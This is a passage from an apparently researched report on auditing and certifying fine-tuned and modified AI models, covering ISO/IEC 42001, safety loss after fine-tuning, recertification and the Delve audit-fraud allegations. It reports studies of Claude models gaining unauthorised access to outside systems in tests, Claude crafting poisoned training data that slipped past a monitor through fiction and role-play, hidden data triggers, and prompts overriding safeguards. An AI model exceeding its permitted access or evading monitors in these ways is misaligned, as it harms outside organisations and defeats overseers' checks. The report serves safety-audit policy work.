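| Does the firm assess its risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a process for checking suppliers? | Yes, unless it justified leaving this out | Yes, unless it justified leaving this out |
| Does the model flag enough uncertain doses? | At most, that it meets the fine-tuner's own target | At most, that it meets the app firm's own target |
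| Is the finished app safe on the ward? | No, because it has not examined the app | No, because no independent minimum applies |

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Neither firm could therefore put the certificate on the app as a safety mark, although a busy buyer may still mistake the certificate for one.

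### How many firms hold a certificate

Nobody publishes an official worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) cites industry estimates of about 350 by mid-2026, while ISMS.online gives a figure of fewer than 500 in early 2026. The figures are compatible, but neither company explains how the organisations were counted. Both also sell products or training related to the standard, and a low count makes certification look like a way for early adopters to stand out.

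ISO's annual survey is the usual official source for counts of management-system certificates, but Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the results, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among the 16 standards it lists. The summary gives 1,474,118 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. If 350 to 500 organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, ISO/IEC 27001 has roughly 190 to 280 times as many certificates.

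This is partly because ISO/IEC 42001 is new. ISO 9001 certificates covered about 2.3 million sites in 2024, roughly four times the 560,000 that ISO 9000 had reached by the end of 2003, or about 7% growth a year. The official counts are also imperfect. The survey's total for ISO 9001 rose 76%, from 837,978 certificates in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. For such an old standard, this more likely reflects a change in reporting than a rush of new firms.

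BSI (2026), a British certification body, reported a much larger figure for interest in the standard, with 26% of organisations taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. A firm can take such steps without applying for an audit, so the figure is weak evidence of the number of certificates.

Unaccredited bodies can also issue certificates. BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked audit providers when it announced its British and Dutch accreditation for the standard (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). BSI competes with those providers, but the warning is reasonable for a market this new. NovelVista and ISMS.online do not specify whether their figures include certificates from unaccredited bodies.

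The best-known holders are large organisations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to hosted models. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) names Anthropic, IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport as certified. It describes Anthropic's certificate of January 2025 as the first, which conflicts with AWS's earlier date. Genesys, a customer-service software company, also lists the certification in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

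These examples include developers, a cloud host, software suppliers and an organisation that uses AI in its own work, but no small fine-tuner or API wrapper. Some of these small firms may well hold certificates, since lists of prominent holders tend to leave out very small firms, but probably not many do. Even if all 350 to 500 certified organisations were among the 4,520 that Cen and colleagues mapped, they would make up only 8% to 11% of the total, and the map is skewed towards large firms.

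ISMS.online advises that certification may be premature for a start-up of five people with no revenue and a product still in prototype. This advice is more credible because the company profits when firms certify. The standard will therefore probably reach many small AI firms only after they have customers, when their products can already do harm.

### Whether certification makes a difference

ISMS.online claims that organisations with formal AI risk frameworks have fewer costly incidents, but gives no data. Even if the claim is true, the frameworks may not be the reason, because these organisations may have been more careful to begin with. The same may be true of firms with Cyber Essentials.

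A lower incident rate among certified firms doesn't by itself show that certification reduced risk. Suppose certified firms had four serious incidents per 100 products last year and uncertified firms had eight. If the rates were five and nine in the year before the certified firms were audited, both fell by one, so certification may have made no difference.

The spread of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 does not resolve this. Corbett's study, for instance, examined how ISO 9000 certification spread, not whether certified firms made better products. Sales are also a poor measure of benefit, since a certified firm may grow faster only because its customers require the certificate.

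Microsoft's rule could allow a better test, since it gives some suppliers a reason to certify they would not otherwise have. Researchers could compare incidents at these suppliers before and after certification with incidents at similar firms that do not sell to Microsoft. They would need to count incidents the same way at every firm. A certified firm has a process for recording failures, so it may record more of them and look less safe than a firm that keeps no records. Suppliers can choose Microsoft's own assessment instead, so those that get the certificate may still be unusually willing to seek it.

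### A shared vocabulary without a shared minimum

ISO/IEC 42001 could be useful even if it does not reduce incidents. Firms that follow it use the same names for roles such as provider, producer and user, so a buyer and supplier can more easily agree on who is responsible for what. NIST, the American standards agency, has matched its guidance on third-party AI risks to the ISO/IEC 42001 guidance on suppliers and shared responsibilities, so a firm that follows one could reuse some of its work for the other. ISO/IEC 42001 also has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, and a certification body can combine the audits. That would help a small firm whose customers ask for several certificates.

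The main criticism is that the standard governs processes but sets no minimum for performance. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard light on detail and says it imposes no prescriptive requirements. More detail would be hard to add for modified models because, according to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a firm retrains it or changes the underlying technology.

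The defence is stronger if the certificate is only one part of a scheme. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but this alone does not create a presumption that certified firms comply with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42006 allows product-certification schemes to use the certificate to avoid repeating tests. An assessor of the clinical app could rely on the certificate for evidence about the firm's policies and responsibilities, and use the time saved to check the doses in the notes.

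## What would an auditor have to examine to certify a modified model?

An auditor tests one set of weights with particular instructions and tools. Firms further down the supply chain can later change all three, so even thorough tests of the developer's original model would not show whether the hospital's app flags uncertain doses.

Safety assessments often cover only the original model. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough by examining 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes. They found that fine-tuning for harmless purposes caused large changes in safety, and that a model could improve on one test while getting worse on another.

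### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights, so it can weaken the refusals even if the new data has nothing to do with danger. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first showed this in 2023. After they fine-tuned a leading model on ordinary instructions and answers, it complied with harmful requests more often. Other researchers have since found the same effect in many open-weight models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. A tool that screens training data for harmful content would find nothing to remove from those examples.

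In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on different types of harmless data and measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths data | Code data | General instructions | Medical data | Legal data |
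|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on the same kind of code data lowered one model's score by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3, so an auditor can't predict the damage from a description of the data. Seth and colleagues conclude that firms should measure the damage for each version they deploy. Each figure comes from a single run with one training recipe, and small differences may be chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests to get a reliable estimate. An auditor of the hospital's app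 would only need to repeat the tests, because the hospital uses one set of weights.

In the experiment closest to the hospital example, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5% to 50.6%. A fine-tuner that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

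Personal information in the training data may make the damage worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after fine-tuning on 5,000 real customer-service messages about bookings, and the damage was greatest when the messages contained personal information. Clinical notes are full of such information, though they differ from booking messages in many other ways.

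Safety losses appear smaller in the modified models that people actually publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public variants of two small models. Safety fell by an average of 4.9 points in the Llama family and did not fall on average in the Qwen family. The Llama average includes a version from before the developer's safety training, which is not really a modification of the safer model. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The sample also favours well-documented models and includes some that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so it can't show how a typical fine-tune affects safety.

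It is also unclear how much harm modified models have caused outside experiments. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The case for testing modified models therefore rests mostly on laboratory results. Those results are consistent enough that auditors can't assume safeguards survive modification, but they don't show how often people get hurt.

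### Why one safety test is not enough

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. A general Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical version of that model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another medical version did so for 4.8%. Medical training does not always destroy a model's safeguards, but buyers can't tell from the label whether it has.

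In a different test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while several other medical models were less safe. Both results could be right, because controlling a care robot is a different task from answering questions about poisons. But a supplier could truthfully advertise whichever result it preferred.

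General tests can also miss the failure that matters to a particular buyer. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests designed to elicit unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. Most of the weakness was therefore there before fine-tuning. A bank that relied on the general test would have missed both the original weakness and the decline.

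None of these studies measured whether a model flags an uncertain dose. Refusing to help a poisoner and noticing that a doctor has dictated an implausible number are different behaviours, and fine-tuning could preserve one without the other. An auditor of the hospital's app would need a test designed to measure whether it flags uncertain doses, ideally using dictations that several doctors agree are uncertain.

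### What instructions and tools can change

The app firm can change the product's behaviour without changing the weights. Williams and colleagues note that people have used carefully written prompts to override safety controls in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A firm can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident, as the app firm does when it asks for tidy notes and the model drops its warnings. An auditor should therefore test the model with the product's real system prompt, including any instructions that the fine-tuner or host adds.

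Tools can make a model's mistakes more harmful. A wrong dose in a draft is a nuisance if a doctor reads it, but if the integrator lets the app write to the patient's record, the same error may reach a nurse. Tools and similar additions can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most such improvements raised test performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost. The EU's one-third compute rule would miss changes that cost so little.

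Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and it was connected to the real internet. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. An auditor who had read the instructions but not checked the connection would have thought the tests were isolated from the internet.

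Parts that work well separately can also fail together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's passing remark leads to a formal report to the employer, although each component has done roughly what its maker intended.

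Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should examine both the components and their combined effects. Testing only the finished product shows that something went wrong but not which firm should fix it. This is persuasive, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If the app firm has two versions each of the model, the system prompt, the filter and the medical reference database, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible products. Running 200 test dictations on each would take 3,200 dictations. The auditor could instead certify one exact combination with 200 dictations and prohibit the other 15 until somebody tests them.

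### Updates that nobody announces

An app can change even if the firm that sells it does nothing. In the API version of the hospital example, the app sends its requests to a model by name. The developer can assign that name to a newer model, and the next dictation will go to a model the auditor never tested. The new model may be better on average and still flag fewer uncertain doses. In the open-weight version, the fine-tuner could replace a file on a model hub without changing the file's name, and the app would fetch the new file the next time the app was installed.

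Some developers sell dated versions of a model that stay the same until the developer retires them. A certificate should require the app firm to use a dated version where it can. The firm would still have to switch when the developer retires that version, so it needs enough notice to test the replacement. If the developer offers only a name that always points to its latest model, an auditor can certify how the app firm responds to model changes, but not how the app will behave after them.

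### Training data that looks safe

An auditor might ask for the fine-tuner's training data and screen it for harmful material. Screening would catch obvious problems, but two experiments from late 2026 show how much it can miss.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its makers did not want. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a certification scheme could accidentally create the same conditions by publishing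 its exact screening tool, because a dishonest fine-tuner could then practise against it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that two datasets that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

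Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Every example in the first dataset includes both the number task and the name Michael, so their effects can't be separated, and training tends to link German with the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without German. That leaves the name as the best explanation for the German, so the model learns to speak German to Michael.

In a similar experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, all written under an unusual instruction to cheat. When the training data contained only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's, so an auditor who used only that instruction would have missed the problem.

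These were small models in controlled experiments, and nobody has shown that the problem is common in commercial fine-tuning. But fine-tuners combine data from several sources. If one supplier sells notes from a single clinic and another sells notes from many clinics, screening each set separately would not show what a model learns from both. The auditor would need to examine the combined data and then test the finished model with the hospital's own wards, names and note templates. Even then, an unusual word that nobody thought to test could trigger a hidden behaviour.

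### How deep an audit can go

A deeper examination can give an auditor more evidence, but it takes more time and more cooperation from firms in the chain. The table shows this tradeoff for the hospital's app. The amounts of effort are assumed for a small product, not quoted by auditors.

| What the auditor examines | What it could reveal | Who must grant access | Assumed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
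| Documents | The app firm has no test for uncertain doses | App firm and fine-tuner | 1–2 days |
| Interviews and logs | Doctors approve drafts within two seconds, or the prompt tells the model to omit caveats | App firm, integrator and hospital | 3–10 days |
| Tests through the interface | The app flags 72% of uncertain doses | App firm and integrator | 5–15 days, plus doctors' time |
| Weights and training data | Fine-tuning removed the warnings, or the training notes never contained any | Fine-tuner, and the developer if its weights are closed | 3–8 weeks of specialist work |
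| Continuous monitoring | The share of flagged doses fell on the day of an update | App firm, integrator and hospital | 2–4 weeks to set up, then 1–2 days a month |

An initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit of an eight-person provider takes about 3.5 days, which is enough time to review documents, conduct some interviews and check a small sample of logs, but not to do much testing.

A document review depends on what the audited firm chose to write down. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an unusually frank example. The three reviewers, from METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers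 disclosed the terms. They expect different terms in future. A certificate should also state what the auditor examined and on what terms, since a hospital would otherwise have trouble telling a careful document review from an investigation.

Logs show what people and systems actually did, but there can be a huge number of them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the ones described above and found three. That search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the filter flagged. It found no other cases as serious. A small app firm would have far fewer logs, but its auditor would have the same difficulty deciding which ones to collect and would normally rely on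 the firm to provide them.

Tests through the interface are the most direct way to find out whether the app flags uncertain doses. They can't show how a model will behave after somebody trains it further. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved this mathematically. Part of a model can be written as two tables of numbers, *W*₁ and *W*₂, that the model applies one after the other. Multiplying the first by another table *A*, and the second by the inverse of *A*, leaves every answer the same:

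(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

Further training adjusts the two tables separately, so the same new data can change the two versions of the model differently. One may stay safe while the other starts to give forbidden answers. No amount of questioning before this training could tell them apart, because until then they give identical answers. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data. Because they built these models deliberately, the experiments show that such models can exist, but not that they are common.

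The proof matters most for the developer's certificate. An auditor who tests only the answers of the developer's model can't promise a fine-tuner that the model will stay safe after fine-tuning. With access to the weights, the auditor could fine-tune several copies on typical data and test those, which would provide useful evidence but not a guarantee. The proof is less of a problem for the finished app, because its weights don't change between releases and the auditor can test each release as it is.

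Access to weights also helps an auditor find the cause of a problem. The auditor could run the same dictations through the model before and after fine-tuning to establish whether the fine-tuner or the app firm lost the warnings. This is fairly easy in the open-weight branch, where anyone can download the original model. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through an API may never hold the weights, so its auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

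Monitoring is the only one of these methods that would catch a silent update soon after it happened. The app firm could run a fixed set of test dictations every night and alert the auditor if the results changed. The hospital could also report how often doctors correct a dose. This is information about patients' care, so it would probably be better to report totals than individual notes.

A January 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits, led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets out four assurance levels based on how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest resembles the time-limited outside tests that leading developers already allow, with limited access. The second gives auditors more access to internal information and staff. At the highest, checks are continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which might be good enough for an international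 treaty. These levels suit a few large developers better than thousands of small firms. An eight-person firm does not need checks that strict, but its certificate could likewise state how much the auditor had to take on trust.

### Schemes that test the system itself

A few schemes already examine more than management processes. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and wider harm to society. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least every three months. Those tests are much more frequent than the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001, but if the app firm changed its product every month, quarterly tests would still leave eight of the 12 versions untested. The hospital would also need the test results, because a pass alone would not show whether the app missed 1% of uncertain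 doses or 10%.

The Swiss CertAInty scheme is more detailed about methods. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe how researchers developed it with the certification company CertX. They drew its requirements from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, and identified 95 technical methods for checking properties such as reliability and robustness. The applicant first rates its system as minimal, limited or high risk. The certifier then checks this rating and assesses riskier systems more strictly.

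The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways to show that a system meets them. Only two of the objectives are classed under safety and five under cybersecurity, compared with 62 under human oversight and 36 under reliability. These counts don't measure importance, since a single safety objective could require a lot of work, and a missed dose warning might count as a reliability failure. The developers plan to add fairness and data privacy.

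Under one of the example objectives, applicants define their own performance measures, state the performance they expect and justify their choice. The scheme would therefore help an auditor choose a sound method for measuring missed dose warnings, but the firm would decide how many are acceptable, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2.

The most useful part of Forster and colleagues' work for certifying modified models may be its software. They keep the requirements in a project-management tool and run many of the technical checks through an automated pipeline. Once an auditor has set up such a pipeline for an app, testing a new version could take hours instead of weeks. Deciding what to test would take the most work, but the auditor would only need to do it occasionally.

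### When to test again

A workable rule for handling changes could start from a list of what the auditor tested, including the exact weights, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters and purpose. The consequences of a change would then depend on which item it affects. If every change voided the certificate, the app firm would stop improving its product or stop reporting changes, but a certificate that survived every change would soon cover a product that no longer existed.

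| Change | Effect on the certificate | What the firm must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on screen, with warnings still visible | Stays valid | Nothing, but the firm records the change |
| Edited system prompt or note template | Covers the new version once it passes | Dose tests and a check for missing text |
| New filter or medical reference database | Covers the new version once it passes | Dose tests on the whole app |
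| Weights stored at lower precision | Covers the new version once it passes | All tests of the app's behaviour |
| More fine-tuning on similar data | Covers the new version once it passes | All tests of behaviour, and a review of the combined data |
| A different original model | Void for the new version | The full assessment |
| Dose suggestions, or permission to write to the patient's record | Void for the new version | The full assessment |
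| A change that the firm concealed | Void for every version | The full assessment, including past records |

The old version would stay certified as long as the firm kept running it unchanged, so customers could keep using it while the firm tested the new one. An urgent security fix would need an exception that let the firm install it immediately and run the tests within, say, three days.

This rule treats all fine-tuning as significant, however little computing power it uses, because its effects can't be known without testing. Maths data barely affected the models that Seth and colleagues tested, but code data had a negligible effect on one model and a disastrous one on another. Repairs need the same treatment. Seth and colleagues partly restored the clinical model's refusal rate, from 57.5% to 72.0%, in under five seconds. In a separate run, a repair applied at full strength cut the model's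 refusal rate to 13.5% and its medical exam score to 20.7%.

A repeated test needs enough cases for the auditor to distinguish a worse model from bad luck. Suppose the certified app flags 95% of uncertain doses, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 90%. With 200 test dictations and a pass mark of 93%, an unchanged app would fail about 8% of the time, and an app that had fallen to 90% would pass about 9% of the time. With only 50 dictations and a pass mark of 94%, each error would occur about a quarter of the time. A firm whose app failed by chance could pay for a second, larger test, but it should not be able to repeat the small one until the app passes.

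A doctor would need ten hours to check 200 results at three minutes each. Twelve updates a year would take 120 hours, or about 15 working days, which is a lot for an eight-person firm. Software could mark the clear cases and leave perhaps 40 for the doctor, reducing the yearly total to 24 hours. The firm could also combine its changes into four releases a year.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each monthly version were allowed to flag one percentage point fewer doses than the previous one, the app could fall from 95% to 83% in a year without failing a test. The auditor should therefore compare every version with the same minimum. A full assessment every year or two would catch changes that the partial tests do not cover, such as new habits among the doctors. The auditor would also have to repeat some of the firm's tests, because the firm has an interest in reporting a pass.

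### Signed records of origin and version

Certification works only if the auditor and the hospital can tell which version of the model they have. A hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, identifies the version more reliably than a file name, which anyone can reuse. If someone changes even one number in the weights, the hash will almost certainly be different. The hospital's software could calculate the hash of the model it is about to run and compare it with the one on the certificate.

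The fine-tuner would then put the hash in a record and sign it digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the record came from the fine-tuner and that nobody had altered it since. The record could also include the hash of the developer's original model, the date, a summary of the changes, and the test results. The app firm would add a signed record for its system prompt and filters, and the integrator would add one for the app's permissions.

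Together, these records would let an auditor trace the app back to the developer's model, even though the hospital has no contract with the developer. They would also make the recertification rule easier to apply. If only the hash of the system prompt had changed, the scheme's register could automatically send a request for the dose tests. If the hash of the original model had changed, the register could mark the new version as uncertified. If the developer discovered a fault in its model, the scheme could use the register to find every certified product built on that model.

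The firms would not have to publish everything. The fine-tuner could record a hash of its training data and keep the data private. If a patient came to harm two years later, an investigator could check that the data the fine-tuner handed over matched the recorded hash. The app firm might not want competitors to see its system prompt, so the public register could show only the prompt's hash, and the auditor could read the text privately.

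A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement could still be false. The fine-tuner could name the wrong original model or record data that it never used. An auditor with access to the weights of both models could check the named original by comparing them, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Proving what data the fine-tuner used is much harder. Many individuals who publish models on Hugging Face also have little reason to sign anything. A certification scheme could still require records from the firms it certifies, and refuse to certify an app whose model has no known origin.

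Hosted models are harder to check because the app firm never receives a file to hash. The developer or cloud host would have to send a signed version number with each answer, and the app could stop and alert the firm if the number changed. The app firm would have to trust the host to report the number honestly. An auditor could inspect the host's release process once for all its customers, and the app firm could use the nightly test dictations as a rough check of its own.

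## How are certificates gamed, and what reduces it?

A supplier can get a certificate it hasn't earned by leaving its riskiest product out of the scope or hiring an auditor known for passing everybody, often without breaking any rule. It can also invent evidence, which is fraud. The table shows how the eight-person app firm in the hospital example could game a certificate, and what might reveal it.

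| Kind of gaming | What the app firm might do | What the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Certify its office network and leave out the app | The scope doesn't name the app, or it lists topics for which the report contains no tests |
| Lenient auditor | Get five quotes and hire the auditor that has never failed a client | The fee is too low to pay for the testing |
| Copied paperwork | Adopt another company's policies unchanged | The policies mention things a firm of eight doesn't have, such as an independent board |
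| Preparation for the audit date | Test its prompts carefully for two weeks a year | Most of the test records date from just before the audit |
| False evidence | Write minutes for a meeting nobody held | The firm can't produce the original records, or the people named in them remember nothing |
| Optimising for a known test | Tune the app on the published test dictations | The app does much worse on dictations the hospital wrote itself |

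Each sign is a reason to ask questions, not proof. Some can be checked with arithmetic alone. For example, if an audit firm signs 400 reports a year and has two qualified people who each work 220 days, they have about one working day between them per report. A checklist in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) includes how many clients an auditor has each year and whether the auditor has business ties to the company that sold the supplier its compliance software.

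Optimising for a known test is a particular problem with AI, because a firm can train its model on the test cases, even by accident. Suppose the app flags 99% of uncertain doses in a published test but only 80% on the ward. The hospital could write 50 new dictations, each with an uncertain dose, and count how many the app misses. An app that flags 99% would almost never miss five or more, while one that flags 80% would miss that many about 98% of the time.

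### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and certificates for the security standard ISO 27001. In January 2026 it claimed to have more than 1,000 customers. Two months later, an anonymous group of former customers, DeepDelver (2026), accused it in *Delve* of faking compliance on a large scale. The group relied on its members' experience with the software and on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, which linked to hundreds of clients' draft reports. Delve denies the accusations, and Chio noted in May that they remained unproven.

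An accountant should write the conclusions of a SOC 2 report only after testing a company's controls, but DeepDelver alleged that Delve reversed this order. According to the group, Delve's software offered each client ready-made policies, a risk assessment with ten standard risks, and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. The client only had to accept them. A script then put the client's name into a master report that already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions. The client added a signature, a few paragraphs about itself, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and an audit firm signed the result.

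DeepDelver also claimed that over 99% of clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, which it described as parts of the same operation in India. One member's company paid Delve $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a test of its defences by hired hackers. Delve had first offered SOC 2 alone for $15,000. Preparation took about four hours plus two for each employee, which would be about 20 hours at a firm of eight. When the company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours.

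The most widely repeated figure is that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver based this on a text search, which found the same sentence about security software in 493 files and an ungrammatical one about policies in 492. This is good evidence of a shared template, but honest firms use templates too, so it doesn't prove that nobody tested anything.

The 259 Type 2 reports, which are supposed to cover how controls worked over a period, are harder to explain. All of them recorded that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because the client had reported none, and all had the same word missing from that sentence. Each also recorded that the client had lost no customers and made no significant changes to key staff. A small firm is quite likely to go three months without reporting an incident. But if each client had a 95% chance of keeping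 all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000.

DeepDelver's most damaging claim is that drafts for real clients already included the auditor's verdict while the space for the client's description was still blank. DeepDelver also found an auditor's report for a test company called "g". It claimed that auditors did not revise the drafts later, and gave two examples in which the final report differed from the draft only by a digital signature.

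The accusers themselves say that one member's company knowingly accepted invented evidence, used the report to sell its product and kept quiet. Its staff therefore have a reason to blame Delve, although people rarely invent a story that makes them look this bad.

### What Delve replied, and what happened next

In its defence, Delve says it does not issue reports. According to IANS, the company said that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, customers can choose their own auditor, and the allegedly fake evidence was standard templates. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and part of a smear campaign, as The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported. They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

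At about the same time, Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of press coverage. These steps suggest that at least some of the audits were poor, but they don't amount to an admission of fraud.

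Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory in early April and asked the founders to leave its programme. Inc. reported that several Delve clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, were moving to rival platforms.

Those who relied on the reports were mostly customers of Delve's clients. DeepDelver's members found that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report. Others asked for the latest risk assessment or penetration test results, which the client could not honestly provide, and some of those deals fell through. According to Chio, at least one public company reportedly advertised its SOC 2 status in SEC filings based on a Delve report.

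Delve's clients included LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models and is part of many AI supply chains. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve, according to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026). In March 2026, hackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* also reports that the hackers got personal data on more than 40,000 of Mercor's contractors.

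Captain Compliance presents the breach as the result of Mercor's trust in Delve, but it gives no evidence that Mercor looked at LiteLLM's certificates. Developers can install the library without asking for certificates. It is unclear whether a genuine audit would have stopped the attack. An auditor might have required two people to approve each release, or might have accepted a process that the stolen credentials could bypass. Captain Compliance advertises one of Delve's competitors on the same page, so it has a reason to make the connection look strong.

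Contractors soon sued Mercor, filing at least seven class actions by late April (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). The one that has received the most attention also names Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Others are ordinary data-breach cases, including one that ComplianceHub.Wiki describes as targeting Mercor alone. If the case against Delve succeeds, a compliance company could owe damages to people several steps down the supply chain with whom it had never dealt. The contractors would presumably have to show that the faulty certification contributed to their loss, which will be difficult if nobody at Mercor read it.

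The accounting profession's published response has been more general, and includes the AICPA's planned guidance for readers of SOC 2 reports. Captain Compliance suggests that accountants who signed conclusions they had not written could also face professional discipline if the allegations are proved. Such discipline would give other accountants a stronger reason to refuse this work than any guidance for readers.

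### Why auditors go easy on clients

In nearly all the schemes described so far, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails the app firm may lose its business to a more lenient competitor. The hospital would prefer a strict audit, but it doesn't hire the auditor and usually sees only the certificate, which looks the same whether the audit took a day or a month. A careful auditor therefore has higher costs and fewer satisfied clients, and gains little in return.

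The risk of getting caught can offset this. Suppose an auditor gains *g* by passing a client without proper tests, the chance that somebody finds out is *d*, and the auditor then loses *L*. Cheating pays if:

*g* > *d* × *L*

If the auditor saves £8,000 by cheating and would lose £500,000 of future business if caught, a detection rate of 1.6% is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But if nobody rechecks audits, the rate may be close to zero, and even a ruinous penalty has little effect. A patient harmed by a missed dose warning might never learn that there had been an audit, let alone that it was bad.

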